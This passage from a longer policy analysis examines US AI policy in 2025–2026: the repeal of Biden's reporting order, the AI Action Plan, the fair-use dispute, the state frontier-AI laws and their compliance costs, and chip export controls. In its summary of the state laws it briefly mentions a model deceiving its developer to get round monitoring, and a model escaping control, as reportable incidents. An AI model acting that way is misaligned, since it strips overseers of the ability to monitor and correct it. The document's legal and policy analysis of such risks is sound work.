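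Three days later Trump signed a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Three presidential advisers were to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, find whatever stood in the way of that policy, and write an action plan within 180 days. Trump called the old policies barriers to innovation but did not name a model that they had delayed. In a December 2025 order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he went further and called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry". Two and a half jobs' worth of paperwork could not have paralyzed the industry, so the phrase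 makes more sense as a description of the rules that Trump feared would follow.

Several other Biden policies outlasted the order:

- The 2024 rules on screening DNA orders still apply to federally funded research.
- Biden's order on building data centres remained until 23 July 2025, when Trump replaced it with his own, according to CounselStack.
- A separate memorandum on AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies lasted until June 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) blamed it for "ideological mandates" and for leaving the military dependent on single suppliers.

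The AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, survived too, under the new name of CAISI.

The government therefore kept people who could test models but lost its power to demand information from the companies that built them. The loss to security depends on how much companies volunteer. The leading developers have said they want to work with federal testers, so officials may still learn a good deal from them. But a company whose model did badly on a weapons test would have the most reason to withhold the result, and the old rule was most useful in that case. Officials also lost their only regular census of large computing clusters, which matter to security regardless of who owns them. The repeal gained almost no speed unless the reports would have led to heavier regulation.

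### Vance in Paris

Vice President Vance presented the new policy to other governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had not come to talk about AI safety, and according to Deseret News (2025), he refused to sign the summit's final statement. *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), by the law firm Mintz, lists his four priorities: making American AI the world's standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and helping workers.

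Vance's case against regulation was mainly economic. He said too many rules "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and would favour the companies that already dominated it. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a defence of "permissionless innovation", the principle that developers should not have to ask before trying something new. The merits of that principle do not depend on competition with China.

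Vance raised national security when he discussed foreign governments. In a passage that Abiri quotes, he said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies and surveillance. Stancy (2025), in *'Deregulatory flavor'*, adds that he cautioned other countries against working with "hostile foreign adversaries" on AI. Theft is a serious danger, but it is a reason to guard models more closely, and three weeks earlier Trump had repealed the rule requiring companies to tell the government how they protected their models.

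Vance also said that the United States led the world in AI and had every component of it, from chip design to applications, according to the Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a country that far ahead is the best able to take precautions. Vance could answer that regulation would erode the lead over time, but he would then need to show which rules would do so and how quickly.

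European governments were also loosening AI rules or renaming AI bodies, but seldom on national security grounds. The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, which Abiri cites, aimed to make Europe a leader in AI and stressed competitiveness. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months, citing late technical standards and the cost to business. The AI Act already exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, so there was less in it to oppose on security grounds. Britain did appeal to security. Three days after Vance's speech, its government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime instead of bias or free speech, while also promising economic growth. But the institute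 had no power to regulate anyone, so the change removed no rules, and the government used security as a reason to keep testing models.

### The Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Its introduction says that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap the military benefits. Like American Global Strategies, the White House expects the lead to last because other countries will build on American technology, so its case does not depend on AGI.

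The introduction compares the contest to the space race, which the United States won partly by spending heavily, and without giving up safety checks. After a fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad in January 1967, NASA flew no crews for 21 months while engineers redesigned the spacecraft, and it still reached the Moon first. NASA could take that long partly because the Soviet programme was having failures of its own.

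Under the plan, federal agencies were to find and remove regulations that hinder AI, consider a state's AI laws when awarding money, and check that the Federal Trade Commission's investigations did not "unduly burden AI innovation". Other measures aim to speed up the construction of data centres and energy infrastructure. The plan states that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has built out its grid. It recommends exempting more data-centre work from environmental review, opening federal land to builders, and extending FAST-41, a federal process for coordinating permits on large projects, to all eligible data centres.

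The claim that rules slow AI development is strongest for building permits. A company can write a safety report while it trains a model, but it can't train one in a building that has no permit. Permit rules protect air, water and neighbours, and don't address whether a model is dangerous. Someone could therefore accept the whole case for faster permits and still want mandatory testing, as Biden evidently did. He signed both the reporting order and the first order on data centres.

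The plan's security measures would have fitted easily into Biden's order. CAISI was to work with developers to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The plan's case for testing is that if America leads the AI race, the dangers in its current models are "likely to be a preview" of what its adversaries will soon have, so the government should study them early. The plan also recommends research into how models work internally. According to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), unpredictable models are hard to use in defence or other areas where lives are at stake. The Institute for Law & AI welcomed both recommendations.

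The Action Plan is stricter than Biden's order on DNA purchases. Laboratories can buy custom-made DNA by post, and a supplier that checks its orders can refuse to make part of a dangerous virus. Biden's order let research funders accept a supplier's own statement that it checked orders. The Action Plan calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", and for a way for suppliers to warn one another about suspicious customers. It also recommends location checks to catch chip smuggling and controls on the parts that go into chip-making machines.

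The fullest account of what followed is the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), which audits progress up to 27 August 2026. It counts 103 recommendations, of which the administration had completed a public output for seven, partly carried out 54 and begun work on nine. The auditors could not verify progress on the other 33, though some of that work may be secret.

| Recommendation | Purpose | Progress by late August 2026 |
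|---|---|---|
| Remove federal rules that hinder AI | Speed | The White House science office asked the public for examples in September 2025 |
| Speed up data-centre permits | Speed | Two projects joined FAST-41, with no evidence yet of shorter waits |
| Open federal land to data centres | Speed | The Energy Department chose four sites, and none had a finished data centre |
| Test models for security risks | Security | CAISI published evaluations of several Chinese models |
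| Screen DNA orders, with enforcement | Security | The 2024 rules still applied, with no new enforcement and no system for warning suppliers |
| Tighten chip controls | Security | The administration had made no major revision to Biden's controls |

The record suggests that the administration pursued security as well as speed. It did the things that an agency can do by publishing a document, but was slower with anything that needed construction, money or enforcement. CAISI's work is the clearest security success. It tested models from the Chinese developers of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, which Biden's reporting rule could not have covered because it applied only to Americans and organisations in America. However, the Wilson Center could not tell whether agencies had used the findings. The failure on DNA screening is harder to defend, because the administration had itself called for enforcement,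 and the rule would slow no AI company and would help against a pathogen designed with any country's model. Officials also drafted a chip export rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" and then withdrew it, according to 3DTested, which cites Reuters.

By July 2026, Whitford and Dress (2026) judged in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the White House's response to new security problems had departed from the plan. A month earlier, Trump had signed an order on the voluntary review of advanced models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* found some of the new order's tasks similar to those in the order he had repealed.

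### Copyright as a matter of national security

Before writing the plan, the White House asked the public for proposals and received 10,068 relevant responses by the March 2025 deadline, according to NITRD, the federal office that published them. OpenAI's submission (Lehane, 2025) opened with the sentence about "global dominance" from Trump's January order. The company wanted relief from state AI laws, looser export rules for AI, and the freedom to train on copyrighted work. ETCentric's *OpenAI and Google Press for Relief on Copyright, State Laws* (2025) reported that Google's submission made largely the same points.

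The boldest claim was about fair use, the American legal doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. OpenAI called applying it to AI "a matter of national security", in a passage reproduced by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a site that follows AI copyright disputes. The company argued that Chinese developers would certainly have "unfettered access" to data, including copyrighted data, and that if American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".

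OpenAI had reason to worry. In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware had ruled that Ross Intelligence infringed copyright by training a rival legal search tool on Thomson Reuters' summaries of court decisions. It's also plausible that a Chinese developer would care little about an American novelist's rights. The argument had support outside the companies too. *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* (Sag, 2025), a submission by a law professor at Emory University, urged the government to be ready to act if courts rejected fair use.

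The argument that losing fair use means losing the race is weak, because companies could still buy permission to train on the works. National security doesn't entitle American shipyards to free steel for warships, even if a Chinese yard gets cheaper steel from the state. A better argument is that getting permission would take too long. One technology company, quoted by Mintz (2025), complained of "highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations" with owners of data. Agreements with millions of authors might take years, but Congress could solve that by letting developers use any work for a fixed fee. Security would then justify quick and certain access to the works, while who pays would be an ordinary dispute about money.

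OpenAI also gave no figure for how much worse a model would be without the disputed works. A developer could estimate this by training two smaller models, one with the works and one without, and comparing them. The security claim would deserve Congress's attention if the loss amounted to years of progress, but not if it amounted to a few weeks.

Writers, actors and directors opposed the companies. The Copyright Alliance's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action* (2025) asked the administration to respect existing copyright law. The Action Plan made no recommendation on copyright, but Trump took the companies' side in his speech at its launch. He said that an AI programme could not succeed if it had to pay for every book and article, and that China did not pay. Yet the administration's legislative framework of March 2026 included both "supporting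 creators" and "enabling innovation" among its topics.

Meanwhile, two court rulings gave developers much of what they wanted, though neither relied on national security. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion. Two days after Alsup's ruling, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had brought too little evidence of harm to their market. He thought training without permission would often be unlawful, and he dismissed the idea that having to pay would stop the technology from developing.

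The settlement is limited evidence against OpenAI's prediction. Anthropic agreed to one of the largest copyright payments in American history and remained at the frontier. According to the Wilson Center, Anthropic's leaders were describing a new model to the White House as an "unstoppable weapon" by March 2026. However, the payment was for pirated copies, and a duty to license every work in a training set could cost far more.

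### Who uses the argument and who gains

In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) wrote to the White House again, this time about electricity. It praised the Action Plan for recognising that the American lead depended on "chips, data, talent and energy", all of which OpenAI needs. Other companies welcomed the plan for their own reasons. The chip designer Arm praised its support for faster construction of data centres and more exports of American AI, in a statement included in The American Presidency Project's collection of endorsements.

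Some people who use the argument have been frank about why they choose it. Responsible Statecraft reports Marc Andreessen as saying that when he mentioned China in meetings in Washington, policymakers who favoured regulation started talking about beating the Chinese. The journalist Shakeel Hashim told the same outlet that experienced lobbyists talk about China "because it works". The argument seems to work best in Congress, where Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that Republicans would support no meaningful AI regulation because American dominance came first. Against California's safety bill, by contrast, companies also relied on economic arguments about innovation.

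Abiri concludes that the belief in deregulation persists because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. In support, he cites psychological research on why leaders tend to prefer hawkish advice and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), one of several papers that dispute whether AI development is a race. This explanation doesn't show that the belief is false, since lobbying and psychology can also help true beliefs spread.

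A speaker's self-interest matters most when nobody else can check the claim. OpenAI profits if Americans believe that China is building power stations faster, but anyone can look up how much capacity each country has added, so its motives hardly matter there. Only the developers know how much worse their models would perform without copyrighted books. They have an obvious reason to publish the figure if it is large, so their silence is a modest reason to suspect that it is not. The same test applies to film studios and publishers, who say that unlicensed training will destroy their markets. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the writers who sued lost because they had not shown such harm.

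## The attempt to stop US states from regulating AI, 2025–2026

After Trump repealed Biden's reporting order, the main binding American rules for frontier models were state laws. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to ban such laws for ten years, and Trump then tried to discourage them by executive order. Both appealed to the race with China, an argument that depends on the premise that safety rules slow AI development too much. The state laws are a good test of that premise because they are specific enough for outsiders to estimate the burden they impose.

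### California's SB 1047

The dispute began in 2024 with SB 1047, the California bill that Andreessen's firm said would let China take the lead. State senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have barred developers from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists other requirements, including yearly audits by outside assessors and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation could have cost a developer up to 10 per cent of what it spent on computing to train the model, and later ones up to 30 per cent. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, adds that the bill placed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power.

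OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the federal government, rather than the states, should regulate frontier models because AI mattered so much to national security and competitiveness. There is a good case for this, since only the federal government has intelligence agencies, controls exports and negotiates with allies. A state attorney general can't see classified evidence about how a model could help an enemy.

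Wiener answered that he would also prefer a federal law, but Congress had not passed one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, sided with Wiener against the company. Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* noted that Wiener had revised the bill after consulting nearly every faction in the field.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, mainly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. The national security argument therefore probably had little effect on his decision. In 2024, people making that argument wanted federal rules in place of state ones. By May 2025, their allies in Congress wanted to stop states from regulating AI before Congress had written any federal rules.

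### The moratorium and the executive order

On 22 May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing nearly all laws regulating AI for ten years. Abiri records that supporters warned the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without the ban. Senator Cruz rewrote the Senate version to use federal broadband money to pressure states. Talks on a five-year compromise collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, since even Cruz voted to remove the ban once the compromise had failed. Supporters tried again that autumn, this time through the annual defence bill, but failed.

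Trump then acted alone. In his order of 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register, he wrote that American companies were in a race with adversaries and must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relies on lawsuits and money:

- The attorney general was to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
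- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States on the list would lose some broadband funding, and other agencies would consider similar conditions on their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override state ones.
- Trump's advisers were to draft a law that preempted conflicting state rules.

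Trump complained that state laws form a patchwork of 50 regimes, force ideological bias into models, and reach beyond state borders. Only the patchwork complaint has much to do with how fast AI is developed. The one law he named, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, concerns how institutions use AI in decisions about people, not catastrophic risk. The draft law was also to leave state rules on data-centre infrastructure in place, apart from general permitting reforms, even though building rules are the most likely to delay developers.

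States kept passing AI laws. California had the most to lose, having enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a frontier AI law eight days after Trump's order. By June 2026, states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warnings not to, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Illinois followed with its own frontier law that summer. Before signing it, Governor JB Pritzker told reporters that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", according to the Daily Herald.

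Meanwhile, the proposals in Congress became milder. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would have preempted state laws for three years instead of ten. It also offered something in exchange, since it would have written existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). The preemption would have covered state laws on AI development, and the draft would have extended to 2035 a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026).

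As of December 2026, no federal law overrides the states' frontier AI rules, and the main federal bills before Congress would leave stronger state laws in place. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to preempt state laws since Trump's order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

### What the state laws require

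Three states have comprehensive laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on the same day, but its main duties begin in 2028.

All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and place most duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They also all define catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. An incident counts only if the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

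A large developer has to do four things:

1. Publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains how the company measures dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft.
2. Publish a report with each new frontier model, no later than the day of release, that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk. The document that developers usually publish with a model can serve as the report.
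3. Tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe.
4. Send the state regular summaries of the risks from models that it uses internally.

The main differences are these:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
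| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Statement of who owns the company | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

None of these laws makes a developer wait for permission. Gluck (2026) points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly requires any particular test. A company must run any test it promises in its framework, so the laws can delay a release indirectly. But the company writes the framework, and a vague one would cause little delay and add little security.

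An earlier, stricter version of the RAISE Act would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that industry groups, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, urged Hochul to veto the bill. She signed it after getting amendments that brought it close to California's law.

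### The case for preemption

State AI laws cover far more than catastrophic risk. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* lists a Colorado law on discrimination, a Washington bill on deepfakes, a California law on disclosing training data and a Utah bill that would make chatbots identify themselves as AI. Each may be sensible on its own, but a company that operates nationally has to work out what all of them mean.

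Under Colorado's 2024 law, as Scott Alexander describes it in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a hospital that uses software to decide which patients to see first would have to assess the software for discrimination every year, tell patients about it and let them appeal against its decisions. If 20 states wrote their own versions, a start-up selling such software would need lawyers and documents for all of them before it had many customers. A large rival could spread the same expense over thousands of hospitals.

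The national security argument is also strongest here. Alexander supports AI safety rules, but he thinks China's best chance of winning is to apply AI to factories, robots and weapons, and that laws like Colorado's could hold American users back. If he is right, a patchwork of rules for AI users could hurt the United States more than any rule for frontier developers.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also objects to state rules for developers. The firm's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* cites the Supreme Court's warnings against "economic Balkanization" and argues that some state proposals would control developers far beyond the state's borders. California's law has this effect in practice, because no leading developer would give up the Californian market or build a separate model for it. A developer's customers in Texas, unlike Californian voters, can't remove the legislators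 who wrote the law.

The burden could also grow. New York's regulator can write further rules under the RAISE Act, and Illinois has already added audits to California's model. *Contra Scott* warns of a regulatory ratchet, citing banking rules after 2008 and aviation rules after the September 11 attacks. A developer might accept the current laws but still fear what other states will add.

### The replies

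The frontier laws are similar enough that they do not form a patchwork of 50 regimes. The three states have in effect created one national standard, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises companies on such rules. Their definitions and main duties are nearly identical, so a developer can write one framework and add an audit for Illinois. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2025 that states might take dramatically different approaches, but on frontier models they have mostly copied California. The threat of preemption may have encouraged them to do so.

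Small companies are also largely exempt. *SB 53 FAQs*, which describes an earlier version of the California bill, estimated that one training run at the threshold would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars. An early-stage start-up can't afford that, and a start-up that could afford it would still avoid most duties until its revenue passed $500 million. SB 53 may also help smaller developers, because it set up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, according to the California State Assembly.

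The federal government could simplify compliance without banning state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that all three laws let developers comply by meeting a federal standard that the state accepts as equivalent, which in Illinois would have to include independent audits. If federal officials wrote a suitable standard, companies could follow it in place of much of the state law, without a new fight over preemption. This would help only people who object to having several sets of rules rather than to the rules themselves.

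Dropping the state laws would also weaken security. Alexander calls SB 53 the strictest AI cybersecurity regulation in force, because it requires developers to explain how they protect unreleased model weights. The law also requires them to do what they have promised, which matters because an explanation alone doesn't stop a spy. *Contra Scott* replies that weights are worth billions and that companies already protect them. Companies do protect them against ordinary thieves, but they may spend less than the country would want on defending against foreign intelligence services, because they bear only part of the loss.

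The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made a different objection. In *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, Dorsey (2025) argued that the country whose people use AI most will win the AI race. She said China can order its people to adopt AI, but Americans have to want to use it. Dorsey reported that 83 per cent of people in China thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. In another survey she cited, 81 per cent of respondents said laws on responsible use would make them more willing to trust AI. She therefore wanted Congress to pass federal standards before preempting conflicting state laws.

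Dorsey's point about the order of events is sound, because preemption without a standard leaves nothing in place of the laws it removes. Her claim about adoption is less certain, because people often use products they tell pollsters they distrust, as they have with social media. Someone worried about a chatbot's advice to a child would also be more reassured by a law on chatbots and children than by a developer's report on biological weapons. The trust argument therefore supports some consumer protections better than it supports the frontier laws.

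### What compliance costs

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, has collected most of the available cost estimates. His *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) compares official figures with estimates from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which he asked to act as compliance officers. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), also by Rinehart, applies a similar method to the RAISE Act as it stood in June 2025, before the amendments.

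| Rule | Official estimate of hours per company | Chatbots' estimates for the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's proposed reporting rule | 333 a year | 280 to 1,140 |
| RAISE Act, before amendment | none | 1,070 to 2,810 |
| California privacy rules: risk assessments | 120 in the first year | 90 to 580 |
| California privacy rules: automated decisions | 240 to 360 in the first year | 80 to 730 |

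The chatbots' estimates for complying with the RAISE Act ranged from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. None of their figures comes from a company's accounts, and Rinehart himself calls the estimates "heroic". He is right to distrust official figures too. In a review he cites, Congress's auditors found that one agency had underestimated a burden by as much as $270 million and another had overestimated one by more than 12 million hours.

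Three industry groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, said the official cost estimate for Biden's reporting rule was far too low. Peko Wan, the head of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, estimated that the rule would cost each developer $570,000 to $815,500 a year, which is still a small amount for a company that trains frontier models.

Rules for AI users cost far more in total, because they cover far more companies. Economists working for California expected its automated-decision rules to cost businesses about $835 million in the first year. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the definitions in another Californian bill, AB 1018, were so broad that the State Water Board warned they might cover Excel workbooks. A cost estimate for one kind of law is a poor guide to the cost of the other, and advocates of preemption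 often combine the two.

A frontier developer would have to spend money on testing as well as paperwork. Alexander estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, have annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million. On that basis, he allows $25 million for a company to do similar work. He guesses that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add about 0.1 per cent. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total nearer to 1 per cent, and he allows perhaps another 1 per cent for future demands such as outside audits. He calculates that an American developer that could have trained a model 10 times as large as China's best could still train one 9.8 times as large after paying these costs.

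*Contra Scott* answers that most of the harm lies outside the direct cost. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, but it slows the rest of the company by much more than that. Engineers wait for approval, managers avoid projects that might raise questions, and talented young researchers may prefer to work where there is less compliance. This is a plausible account of large organisations, but *Contra Scott* does not measure the slowdown and concedes that the lawyers may prevent enough trouble to be worth it.

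### A worked example

The calculation below estimates how large the hidden slowdown would have to be before it mattered. It assumes a developer that obeys the RAISE Act and a rival that loses no time, and it uses a high cost figure wherever there is a choice.

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork in the first year | 2,810 hours | Sourced: highest chatbot estimate, for the stricter bill |
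| Cost of an hour | $395 | Sourced: a market rate for software engineers cited by Rinehart |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | $25 million | Assumed, following Alexander |
| Training budget | $25 billion | Assumed, following Alexander's lower figure |
| Slowdown from all causes | 1 per cent | Assumed, by treating Alexander's 1 per cent of cost as 1 per cent of time |
| Period | 2 years | Assumed |
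| American lead | 6 months, or 180 days | Assumed |

The paperwork costs 2,810 × $395, or about $1.1 million. With testing, the total is $26.1 million, or 0.1 per cent of the training budget. If the budget were only $1 billion, the share would be 2.6 per cent. A 1 per cent slowdown over two years delays the developer by about seven days, or 4 per cent of its lead.

If *Contra Scott* is right and the slowdown is 10 per cent, the developer loses 73 days, and the law becomes a serious burden. It would take a 25 per cent slowdown to use up the whole six months. It's hard to see how publishing a framework and a report could slow a company with thousands of staff that much, but 10 per cent is not absurd for a badly run company.

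A mandatory review before release would be another matter, since it stops the clock for everyone at the company who is waiting to sell the model:

| Rule | Days lost | Left of a six-month lead | Left of a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| State law, 1 per cent slowdown | 7 | 173 days | 83 days |
| State law, 10 per cent slowdown | 73 | 107 days | 17 days |
| 30-day review | 30 | 150 days | 60 days |
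| 180-day review | 180 | nothing | rival leads by 90 days |

Assuming a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a month, a 30-day review would also cost about $1 billion in lost sales, or 4 per cent of the training budget, and a 180-day review about $6 billion, or 24 per cent.

The table counts each review once, which is correct if the company keeps developing its next model during the review. If it has to stop because it needs the revenue or its customers' experience with the model, four 30-day reviews in a row would add up to a 120-day delay. The loss would be smaller if the company could keep using the model internally during the review, or if the armed forces got it early. It would also be smaller because competitors that copy the model by distillation, or learn from its release that a method works, would have to wait too.

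The premise that safety rules slow AI development too much is therefore a weak objection to the state laws on frontier models, unless the laws' hidden effects are many times larger than their visible ones. It is a strong objection to a six-month review that binds only American companies, and a moderate one to a 30-day review.

### Whether regulation can speed up innovation

Abiri goes further and argues that good regulation often helps innovation. Besides the British trial scheme and the faster American drug reviews, he cites IBM's report that shared standards for recording where data came from cut its time for clearing outside data by 58 per cent. He credits California's electric-car mandate with helping to create Tesla, and cites a review of 58 studies in which environmental rules tended to encourage innovation. He also relies on the law professor Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's technology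 gap mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration policy, and much less on digital regulation.

Few of these cases measure the speed of AI development. Clearing data is one step in building a model, and IBM was describing its own governance programme. The British companies that attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers had completed the trial scheme successfully, so they may have been better companies to begin with. A safety report doesn't create a new market for AI models in the way that an electric-car mandate creates customers for electric cars.

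Abiri also cites a mathematical model in which strict AI regulation becomes the best policy when foreign competition is intense. But that model ranks policies by consumer welfare, and a country could improve consumer welfare and still lose a military lead.

### Voters and campaign money

Both sides took the dispute into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had introduced the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta funded its own groups. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

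Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, but that few people had based their votes on AI outside some local races and ballot measures. The results are therefore poor evidence of what voters think about preemption.

Polls are more direct, though the answers depend heavily on the question. In a late-2025 poll cited by Dorsey, 57 per cent of Americans opposed adding AI preemption to the defence bill and 19 per cent supported it. In the same poll, 90 per cent wanted Congress to prioritise protecting children from harmful chatbots over advancing and subsidising the AI industry. Almost anyone would choose protecting children in that comparison, and neither question mentioned a cost to security.

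A Gallup survey in spring 2025 came closer to the real trade-off by asking whether the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America in its competition with China, so the sponsor had no obvious reason to want that answer. But the question did not mention China or the length of the delay. A harder question would be whether people would accept a 30-day safety review if it cut the American lead over China from six months to five.

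The new Congress could still replace the state laws with a federal one. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the midterms to leave the differing state laws in place but thinks they could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump would have to sign a federal standard into law, and in his December order he asked for a "minimally burdensome" one.

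## Sales of AI chips to China, 2022–2026

Chip export controls restrict what American companies can sell abroad, in order to slow China, and people cite national security both for and against them. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" and wanted the door to China "slammed shut" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The witness, Jensen Huang, heads Nvidia, which designs most of the world's leading AI chips. He agreed that America must win the race (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026), but he has argued for years that selling chips to China helps America win it.

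Both men assume that an American lead can last, but they disagree about whether that depends on keeping computing power away from China or on keeping China as a customer.

### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence based on their performance. Its first rule, in October 2022, required a licence only for chips that reached both of two limits. The first limit was on processing power, calculated as trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scored 312 × 16, or 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. The second limit was on the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because thousands of chips work together to train a large model.

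Nvidia responded by selling China chips with slower connections and the same processing power. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added one for processing power per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored about 2,370, just under a limit of 2,400. The rule did not cover how fast a chip reads its memory, and the H20 did this very quickly, which made it good for running models even though it was slow at training them. Engineers can design around any fixed limit, and BIS has had to keep revising its limits.

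Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses a licence application unless it finds a strong reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each sale individually. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence for goods that other buyers can get without one.

The rules have to cover sales to other countries too, because a buyer in Malaysia can send a chip on to China or rent it to a Chinese company over the internet.

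### Four years of changes

| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted advanced chips and chip-making machines |
| October 2023 | Closed the gap that let Nvidia sell chips with slower connections |
| January 2025 | Issued the "diffusion rule", which extended chip controls to most of the world |
| April 2025 | Blocked sales of the H20 to China |
| May 2025 | Stopped enforcing the diffusion rule |
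| July 2025 | Allowed the H20 again |
| December 2025 | Agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200 |
| January 2026 | Began reviewing H200 sales case by case |
| November 2026 | Restricted China's remote use of chips in other countries |

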